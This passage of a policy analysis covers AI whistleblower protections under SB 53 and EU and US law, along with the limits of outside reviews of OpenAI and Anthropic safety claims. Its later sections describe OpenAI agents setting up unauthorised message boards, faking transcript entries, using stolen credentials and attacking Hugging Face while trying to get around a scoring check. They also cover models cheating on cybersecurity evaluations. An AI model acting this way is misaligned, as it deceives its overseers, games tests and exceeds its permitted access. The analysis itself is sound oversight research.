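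The institute also says the external channels have no confidentiality requirements. This seems too pessimistic about the attorney general's whistleblower hotline, which SB 53 lets covered employees use. The California Senate Judiciary Committee notes that officials must keep a caller's identity confidential during the initial review. Callers have no guarantee of confidentiality after that review.

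#### Proof and remedies

Suppose a safety researcher tells the attorney general about a skipped test, and the company fires them a month later, citing poor performance. In court, the researcher has to show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the firing. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have fired them anyway for legitimate reasons. Putting this burden on the company is a big advantage for the researcher, because the company has most of the evidence about its own motives.

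The researcher can also ask for a temporary order before trial, for example to get their job back. They need to show only reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred. The judge must consider whether the dismissal would frighten other covered employees, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order.

Lawyers disagree about whether employees can claim damages under SB 53. Greenberg Traurig's *California expands whistleblower retaliation protections for employees in the AI sector* (2025) advises employers that covered employees can, while Tech Policy Press' *California's new AI law misses the mark on whistleblower protections* criticises the law for not including compensatory or punitive damages. The text mentions legal fees and court orders but not damages. But it keeps every remedy available under other state laws, and an employee who reports a violation of the law can get damages under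 the general whistleblower law. The uncertainty therefore mostly affects people who report dangers that don't break the law. They might have to rely on the older rule that an employer can't fire someone for a reason that violates public policy.

The penalties for retaliating against whistleblowers are small. SB 53's $1 million penalty doesn't cover retaliation, and the Institute for Law & AI puts the state's maximum fine for it at $10,000 per violation. A large developer faces a greater risk from the employee's own lawsuit, which could expose the company's internal messages.

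### Did the late amendments leave most staff outside?

Early drafts of SB 53 protected all employees, contractors and board members. Amendments made between September 2 and 5, 2025 restricted the new protections to covered employees. The San Francisco Public Press concluded that the law excludes thousands of staff and protects people only after someone has been hurt, except when they correctly predict a catastrophe.

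The second claim is mostly wrong. The list of critical safety incidents, most of which require an injury, determines which employees are covered, not what they can report. A covered employee can report a danger before anything happens and needs only reasonable cause to believe it exists. They can also report any violation of SB 53, such as a missing transparency report, even if it hurt no one.

The first claim is right about dangers that break no law. If a product engineer thinks a planned release could kill hundreds of people, but the company has broken no rule, SB 53 doesn't protect the engineer. If the company has lied about the danger, however, the general whistleblower law protects the engineer, because SB 53 makes false statements about catastrophic risk illegal and the general law covers every employee. SB 53 states explicitly that it doesn't limit this right. The amendments therefore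 weakened protection for exposing false disclosures less than the critics suggest.

Contractors are the main gap, because neither SB 53 nor the general whistleblower law covers them. AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour, so they may know which tests took place. A July draft would have protected outside firms that assess catastrophic risk, along with those firms' employees, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The final text has no such clause. An evaluation company can't fire an employee for reporting a developer's violation to the state, but SB 53 doesn't stop the developer from ending the evaluation company's contract over the report.

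Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the bill's sponsoring groups, defended the compromise. He told the San Francisco Public Press that AI companies worried about trade secrets, and that protecting too many people might lead to more unfair use of the protections. The concern about trade secrets is a better reason to limit who can receive a report than to exclude contractors, since the attorney general can keep a trade secret confidential no matter who reveals it.

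### The EU, Congress and the chemical industry

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields, and since August 2, 2026 it has also protected those who report breaches of the AI Act. It covers contractors, job applicants, shareholders and people who work for suppliers. Cancelling a supplier's contract counts as retaliation, so a developer couldn't lawfully drop an evaluation company because one of its staff had reported the developer to the AI Office. The office has accepted anonymous reports through a secure online tool since November 2025.

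The EU directive also protects people who go public after reporting to an authority that has taken no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. People can go public immediately if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public.

Like California's general law, the directive covers reports of legal breaches rather than reports of dangers that break no law. This matters less in the EU because the AI Act requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so ignoring a serious danger is often a breach. The directive's geographic reach is a bigger limit, because an employee in San Francisco can use the AI Office's tool, but European employment law probably won't protect them from dismissal.

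U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with bipartisan support. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law or a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no 50-person threshold for the danger. A whistleblower who won could get their job back, with double back pay and damages. Whistleblowers could also go to court even if they had agreed to settle disputes by private arbitration.

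Neither chamber appears to have passed the bill. If it doesn't become law before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

EPCRA has no whistleblower protection of its own. Workers have to rely on other environmental laws, such as the Superfund law and the Clean Air Act, which give them only 30 days to complain to the Department of Labor about retaliation. A worker who reports a hidden chemical spill is probably covered, because the Superfund law also requires companies to report many spills. A worker who reports only wrong numbers on a toxic release form has a weaker case. This gap is less serious than it would be at an AI company, because inspectors have other ways to check the form.

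### Thirty whistleblowers

These laws are all based on the assumption that protection will make people more willing to report. Beri and Baker (2026) looked for evidence of this in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*. They drew the cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers published by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a group that supports whistleblowers. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and came from 15 industries.

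Beri spent between 90 minutes and three hours on a typical case, using interviews and news reports to fill in 58 fields about the person, the organisation and what happened. If the sources didn't answer a question, Beri left the field blank. Many of the results are therefore ranges, with all unknown cases counted as "no" for the lower figure and "yes" for the higher one.

| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
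|---|---|
| Had a moral motive, at least in part | At least 87% |
| Had a grudge | At least 33% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Tried to stay anonymous | 13% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Lost their job unjustly | 20–30% |
| Suffered harm to their career | 43–57% |

At least 90% of the whistleblowers were insiders. Half made their first report to someone outside the organisation, but at least 83% had done so by their last report. This suggests that many people report to their employer first and go elsewhere when nothing changes. In at least 40% of cases, the whistleblower doubted that anyone would act on the report.

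Only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them, so the low figure for financial motives doesn't show that money is unimportant. Beri and Baker also cite a review of experiments which found that rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing.

Four people in Beri and Baker's sample of well-known whistleblowers tried to stay anonymous, and two of them were later identified. One was Reality Winner, who leaked a document about Russian interference in US elections. Beri and Baker think, almost certainly correctly, that their sample understates how often whistleblowers seek anonymity, because cases with a named hero are more likely to become famous.

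The same problem affects the other results. Everyone in the sample spoke up and got attention, so the study can't show how many people in the same position stayed silent, or whether better protection would have changed their minds. The retaliation figure could be wrong in either direction. Dramatic retaliation helps make a case famous, which would push the figure up, but a quietly missed promotion may never reach a newspaper. Even if the cases had been typical, a sample of 30 would leave a margin of error of about 17 percentage points.

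Motives are particularly hard to establish because whistleblowers have good reason to describe themselves as principled. Beri tried to correct for this by comparing several people's accounts and looking at what each person stood to gain. But the paper doesn't report a second person coding the cases independently, so the 87% figure depends heavily on one researcher's judgment.

### Paying people to report

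The SEC has paid whistleblowers since Congress created its reward scheme in 2010. Someone who gives the agency original information can receive 10% to 30% of the money it collects if the sanctions exceed $1 million. They can stay anonymous if they report through a lawyer. Rewards come from a fund that the SEC fills with sanctions, so they don't reduce what defrauded investors get back.

Beri and Baker report that the SEC's whistleblower scheme had brought in more than $4 billion in penalties by 2023. In 2024 the SEC received about 24,980 tips and rewarded 47 people. Two people sent more than half of those tips, so the share of tipsters who were rewarded is higher than these totals suggest. The SEC still has to read every tip, and critics say its team of 30 to 50 people is far too small.

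#### What would pay for an AI reward?

A whistleblower award scheme like the SEC's wouldn't work well under SB 53. The law caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so the penalty for a single violation could never exceed the SEC's minimum for an award. Without that minimum, a whistleblower would get between $100,000 and $300,000 of a maximum penalty.

That is not much money to a senior AI researcher with $2 million of unvested stock. If they have a 20% chance of being fired and losing that stock, which is the bottom of Beri and Baker's range for unjust dismissals, reporting costs them $400,000 on average, more than the maximum reward. The 20% comes from famous cases and may be too high, but the reward is also far from certain.

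A state could raise the penalties. In the earlier example of a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum EU fine was $600 million, so a 10% reward would be $60 million. But the EU's directive doesn't require governments to pay rewards, so the EU, which has the largest fines, currently offers whistleblowers no share of them.

Fees could also fund whistleblower rewards. New York and Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of running their laws, and could raise those fees to finance a reward fund. Rewards would then not depend on the size of the penalty, and could replace the salary and stock that a whistleblower had lost.

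Beri and Baker warn that a reward should always be smaller than the penalty. Otherwise an employee and a company could arrange a violation, pay the penalty and share the profit. With a $1 million penalty and a $5 million reward, they would have $4 million to divide. A large developer would probably not risk its reputation for that, but a small one might. The fund could reduce the danger by paying only for losses that the whistleblower can prove, and nothing to anyone who planned the violation.

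Some AI company employees can already earn rewards under other laws. If a developer misleads its investors about safety, an employee can report it to the SEC, even if the company is private. If a developer lies to win a government contract, an employee can sue on the government's behalf under the False Claims Act and keep up to 30% of what the government recovers. Neither route covers a false claim that misled only the public.

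### The dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Two months earlier, fifteen state attorneys general had told the company to make sure nobody suffered for protected whistleblowing about the Hugging Face attack.

Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI told him it fired him for how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator it had brought in to investigate the attack. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that he said talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI gave him no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. The three researchers wrote in a public letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that he had been careful to remove sensitive details before sharing material.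 Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

OpenAI wrote that a "thorough investigation" had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI also sent staff a memo. The company hasn't publicly identified the information or the policies.

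Both accounts could be largely true. Korbak may have told METR something company policy didn't allow him to share, and may also have thought METR needed it to investigate properly. An outsider would need to know what he shared and whether OpenAI normally fires people for similar breaches.

The researchers wrote that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had made staff less willing to disagree openly about safety. This could matter even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals. In the earlier example, ten employees who each had a 3% chance of reporting a lie were enough to make lying unprofitable. If fear cuts each person's chance to 1.5%, the chance of a penalty falls from about 30% to about 18%, which makes lying profitable again.

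#### Would the law protect a conversation with an evaluator?

The three worked on safety, so they were probably covered employees if California law governed their contracts. But METR is a private non-profit, and whistleblower laws mostly protect reports to the government or inside the company.

| Law | Is talking to an outside evaluator protected? |
|---|---|
| SB 53 and California's general law | Probably not, because an evaluator is neither a public authority nor a manager |
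| EU Whistleblower Directive | Probably not, unless the company has appointed the evaluator to receive internal reports |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Perhaps, if a court decides that an evaluator investigating for the company is working for it |
| Environmental laws that cover chemical workers | Probably not, because they mainly protect reports to the government and employers |

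A claim under SB 53 would therefore probably have to rest on what the researchers told people inside OpenAI. If one of them warned a manager about a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53, that warning was protected. The researcher would need to show that the warning contributed to the dismissal, and OpenAI would have to prove that it would have fired the researcher anyway for the conversations with METR. It isn't publicly known whether any of the researchers gave such a warning.

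This is a serious gap, because an evaluator can check a company's claims only if the staff answer its questions honestly. An employee who isn't sure whether they could be fired for an answer will probably say less. Legislators could fix this by adding company-appointed evaluators to the list of protected recipients. The company already trusts these evaluators with confidential information, so the usual objection about trade secrets is weaker.

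None of the three appears to have sued OpenAI by early December 2026. They still have time, since SB 53 sets no filing deadline and California normally allows three years for claims based on a statute. If their contracts require arbitration, a dispute could also be under way without the public knowing.

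## Outside reviews of AI companies' safety claims

METR, the evaluator that Korbak had talked to, was at OpenAI by invitation and had no legal right of access. OpenAI chose the dates METR could investigate and could remove non-public details from its report. Most outside reviews of AI companies work similarly. Reviewers may see things the public can't, but only if the company agrees to show them.

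METR is a non-profit and took no payment from OpenAI, so it avoids the arrangement that made auditors in Gujarat lenient, in which the companies being audited paid the auditors. But METR still needs AI companies to give it access for future reviews.

### Anthropic's claim that the risk was low

Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that its models would cause a catastrophe by acting against its intentions from "very low" in February to "low" in August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The new rating applied to its models as of July 15, including one it had never released.

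The argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is a chain of claims, of which these are the main ones:

1. The models probably have no strong abilities that they could hide from Anthropic.
2. The misbehaviour that Anthropic already knows about is unlikely to do much harm.
3. A severe tendency to misbehave in all situations, which Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely. One that appears only in some situations adds little to the expected harm.
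4. If a model did misbehave, Anthropic's monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed part of Anthropic's Risk Report for METR in October 2026 (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded. They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the methods used would have detected a higher risk.

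METR's agreement with Anthropic is weaker support for the company's safety claims than it sounds. If a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to do much damage, the next model may not be safe, and Anthropic releases new models every few months.

#### What the reviewers saw

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the Risk Report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". They could judge whether the report's evidence supported its conclusion, but had little chance of discovering errors in the evidence itself, such as a misreported test result.

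The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who read only the public version would have overrated the monitoring and had no way to find out.

Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since describing how monitoring fails could help someone evade it. Such a description could also embarrass the company. Readers can't examine the examples to decide which reason is more convincing, so they have to trust METR's judgment about what the examples implied.

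Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review. To its credit, it did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its feedback. But when a company has the right to veto reviews, it is hard to draw conclusions from the published ones, because outsiders can't tell how many were blocked.

Reviews without legal force can still improve a company's documents. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. METR then wrote an updated review, expecting Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines the two had discussed.

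#### Better access and more redactions

METR wrote the October review under older terms. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR staff received company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what this team publishes (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can still require redactions.

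METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic, using its right to redact for the first time, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

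In October, METR saw one document, and Anthropic removed nothing from the review. In November, METR saw far more, but readers got little of the best evidence. Better access made METR's conclusions more reliable but harder for anyone else to check.

In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI had greatly sped up its research, but had not doubled its pace. The private version put the central estimate just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from one of Anthropic's indicators that research was going 1.97 times as fast.

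The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate, so it would be hard to call false. But nobody can measure research speed precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2, and the public version sounded more certain than the private one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but concluded that the models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

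### The investigation at OpenAI

METR's August investigation of the Hugging Face attack better shows what outsiders can establish, because OpenAI let the investigators read raw records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for the research group Redwood Research.

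OpenAI had been testing its agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. In each task, the agent had to break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into that way. Agents given impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat.

The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they all installed software through the same internal system. On July 8 one of them used that system to leave messages for the others. About 1,200 agents eventually sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the flags, but they believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts and reject any flag they hadn't earned. After that, they mostly worked on getting around this check. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face,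 apparently to learn how the scoring worked rather than to steal the answers.

As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never built the check. The agents could have handed in the generated flags and passed.

#### Checking records that the company supplied

The investigators had planned to stay two days. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the sample was poor for estimating how many agents had used the message board without attacking anyone. After the investigators pointed out that the data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and provided 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for use of the main message board. Some were also in the first set. The investigators also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers.

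To test whether the transcripts were complete, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of board activity, although parts of many transcripts were missing.

Other auditors could copy this check, which is good at finding accidental gaps or crude attempts to remove transcripts. But OpenAI supplied both sets of records, so the check couldn't detect whether a company had deleted both an agent's messages and its transcript. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw nothing to suggest otherwise.

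The agents could also tamper with the evidence. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that an agent had faked to make it look as if it had run a different command. The fakes that the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot. OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, after agents had gained administrator access to the computers that hosted it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages but couldn't rule it out.

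The investigators couldn't read all this material in six days, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models that had taken part in the attack, for much of the analysis. It made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, and it was too charitable to the agents it was studying. For example, when an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless-looking description, the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but weren't confident they would have caught it if it had.

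#### What the investigators agreed not to examine

The investigation covered June 26 to July 13, dates that OpenAI had set, and almost all the transcripts were from July 7 or later. It was limited to seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. Several others were out of scope:

| Question outside the scope | Why an outsider would want to know |
|---|---|
| What happened in earlier incidents during training? | OpenAI might have had warnings |
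| How did agents break into OpenAI's own systems after July 13? | The danger may have continued after the attack |
| Would the filters that OpenAI had switched off have stopped the attack? | It helps to show whether the safeguards were adequate |
| How well did OpenAI investigate, and will its planned changes work? | It could happen again |
| Are the claims in OpenAI's own report true? | Most people will rely on that report |

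The investigators did offer an opinion about the filters, which they thought would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

The investigators had practical reasons for a narrow scope, since they had very little time and OpenAI was still working out what had happened. But the questions they left out are among those that matter most in California's lawsuit. A completely accurate account of the agents' behaviour can still provide almost no information about whether the company behaved well.

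The one partial exception is a footnote stating that several OpenAI researchers told the investigators these models had been creating unauthorised message boards since at least May. This fits California's allegation that OpenAI missed or ignored warning signs, though it isn't clear when the researchers first noticed them.

OpenAI could also redact non-public information. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public report, so they paraphrased others. They stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

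The reviewers were unusually frank about the pressure of working by invitation. They knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. By contrast, the National Transportation Safety Board doesn't need an airline's permission to investigate a crash in the United States, so it has much less reason to worry about being invited back.

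### Testing a model after its release

Once a company has released a model, anyone with an account can test it and publish the results without asking the company's permission. For example, they can measure how often the model cheats on the tasks they give it.

The UK government's AI Security Institute found in July that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of tests.

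An average like this can hide whether a model cheats often in a few scenarios or occasionally in all of them. If a tester ran 25 scenarios equally often, a model that always cheated in one and never in the rest would score 4%, and so would a model that cheated in 4% of the runs of every scenario. A customer might be happy to use the first model for everything except the kind of task in which it cheats.

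Different testers' results are hard to compare. The institute counted as cheating any action that was out of scope or explicitly prohibited, and a tester with a narrower definition would have reported less cheating by the same model.

Public tests are most useful to enforcement as grounds for an investigation. Suppose a company writes in its system card that its model almost never cheats, and outsiders then find it cheating in half of their runs. This wouldn't prove that the company lied, since it may have used easier tests, but it would give an attorney general a good reason to subpoena the company's results.

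Outside testers can't check the models that a company keeps to itself. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, so no customer could have tested it. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, but with its cybersecurity filters turned off, so a customer testing the public version would have tested a safer set-up than the one used in the attack.

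Testers can't learn much about security this way either. A chatbot gives the same answers whether or not someone has stolen a copy of its weights, and an outsider who tries to break into the company to test its defences is probably committing a crime.

### Four kinds of safety claim

How hard a claim is to check depends mostly on where the evidence is.

| Claim | What it takes to check | Who can do it without the company's consent |
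|---|---|---|
| "We have published a safety framework" | The company's website and saved copies of older versions | Anyone |
| "Our released model rarely cheats" | An account, a good test and money to run it many times | Almost anyone |
| "We tested the model for help with biological weapons before release" | Dated test records and staff who can explain them | A state with a subpoena, the European Commission, or an Illinois auditor from 2028 |
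| "We monitor our agents and have had no other serious incidents" | Wide access to logs, systems and staff over a long period | A state or the Commission in part, but probably nobody completely |

Outside reviewers can easily check whether a company has published a document, but publication doesn't show that anything in it is true. The Midas Project could check more by comparing documents with each other, but this wasn't enough when it needed to know what OpenAI was doing internally.

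A claim about a particular test can be fairly easy to verify, because one set of genuine records may be enough. A claim that something didn't happen is much harder to verify, as Anthropic found when it looked for cases in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts that found three incidents, which the company disclosed in July. While gathering transcripts for METR in August, the company noticed some that the search had missed, including one that contained a fourth incident, from January.

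Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Anthropic used Claude to review. It found no other incidents as serious. METR's six staff couldn't have repeated this by hand. At one minute per flagged transcript, working 2,000 hours a year each, they would need almost 13 years. They could check a random sample instead, but would probably miss an incident that appeared in only a handful of transcripts.

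Encouragingly, Anthropic found the fourth incident because it was preparing for an outside review. A company that expects an audit has a reason to check its own records first, which can lead it to correct a false claim before the auditor starts work.

Another of Anthropic's disclosures shows how little a customer can see. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons weren't running on chats with its contractors. The Next Web reported 133 million such chats. Someone testing the public product would presumably have found the filters on and seen no problem. The public learned of the gap because Anthropic disclosed it in its Risk Report.

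A claim that "the risk is low" doesn't fit in the table because it combines several kinds of facts with a judgment about what they show together. METR could agree with Anthropic's rating while distrusting much of the argument for it.

### Standing access without a state inspector

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper from January, proposes four levels of assurance, each with more access than the last.

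- At the lowest level, auditors spend a few weeks on one AI system. They can use several versions of the model and see a limited amount of non-public information.
- A more demanding audit lasts for months and covers the company's practices as well as its models. The auditors can partly see inside the model, read internal documents such as unredacted safety cases, interview staff from several departments and do some continuous monitoring.
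- At the highest level, verification is continuous and can detect a company that is actively trying to deceive the auditors. The paper calls this "treaty-grade".

The scale would make it harder for a company to advertise an "independent audit" without revealing how little the auditor saw. METR's own work doesn't fit the scale neatly. Its October review of the misalignment claims involved less access than the lowest level, while its August investigation at OpenAI examined a few days of one incident in unusual detail.

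METR has also tried reviewing whole companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot study, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part, of the risk that AI agents used inside the companies would go rogue. In a progress report that June, METR (2026) argued that for misalignment risks, repeating such assessments at intervals is much more promising than reviewing one model when it goes on sale. The Hugging Face attack a month later strongly supports this view, since it mostly involved a model that never went on sale.

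Anthropic has now made a general commitment to give outside reviewers standing access. It has signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. It is also working with Accenture and SecureBio and has had early discussions with Hugging Face.

#### Are the evaluators independent?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has only authority that Anthropic can take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared building where some of those employees also work. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have a conflict of interest.

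Anthropic also requires independence and wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess. METR's published work also suggests that it isn't beholden to the companies it evaluates. It called Anthropic's evidence far from adequate and told the public that most of the best evidence in another report was missing. But friendships could affect which questions an evaluator asks, and an outsider wouldn't see that in the finished report. Using several evaluators with different backgrounds would help, and so would a rule about personal ties like the one for accountants.

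Staffing is a serious problem. Six people can check whether particular tests took place, but they can't watch thousands of employees and millions of AI agents. AI can do some of the reading, but the OpenAI investigation shows that this is still unreliable.

#### Can the company end the access?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. I think the comparison makes the arrangement look stronger than it is. A bank can't tell its supervisor to leave, and the supervisor can order it to fix problems, whereas METR can do little more than publish its findings.

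The best argument that a company would not end an evaluator's access is that doing so would be embarrassing. If METR announced that Anthropic had ended its access, customers, journalists and attorneys general would want to know why. This deterrent works only if the evaluator is free to say so publicly. It also does not affect companies that never let evaluators in, which probably include those with the most to hide.

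Under SB 53, a large developer could make its promise to give evaluators access more binding by writing it into its safety framework. Refusing access would then break the law, and the company could drop the commitment only by publicly justifying the change.

#### Is it too early for audits?

Cotra (2026) objects in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify. Cotra argues that auditors have no proper standard to apply because there is no settled way to measure the risk, and that outside investigators should instead work like scientists, looking for new evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. Cotra took part in the OpenAI investigation but wrote the piece in a personal capacity.

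Publishing the evidence behind a review would let competitors copy safety methods that work and let researchers outside the industry join the debate. It would also expose bad evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can tell whether its investigation was thorough or a superficial one done to please the company.

Cotra seems right about claims such as "the risk is low", but an auditor doesn't need a science of AI risk to find out whether a company ran a particular test. Many statements that a state could penalize under SB 53 are of this simpler kind. It makes sense to audit those now and treat the bigger questions as research.

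The heavy redactions in November are a bigger problem for Cotra's proposal. Companies won't willingly publish details that help their competitors, and Cotra accepts that some secrecy is unavoidable. One compromise would be to let a second evaluator, which the first didn't choose, read the unredacted evidence and publish whether it agrees.

#### What if an evaluator finds a lie?

Suppose METR discovered that Anthropic had never run a test described in a system card. METR could publish this under the current terms, but Anthropic might redact the details as confidential. METR could still disclose that an important finding depended on redacted information, so an attorney general would know what to investigate. SB 53 doesn't require an evaluator to report a suspected violation to the state, and an evaluator that did so might never get access to an AI company again.

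The attorney general could subpoena the evaluator's notes as well as the company's records. Companies might respond by showing evaluators less, so it would be better to settle in advance when evaluators may share evidence. An access agreement could let the evaluator take evidence of a false public statement to the attorney general without the company's approval, and a company that refused to sign such a clause would have to explain why.
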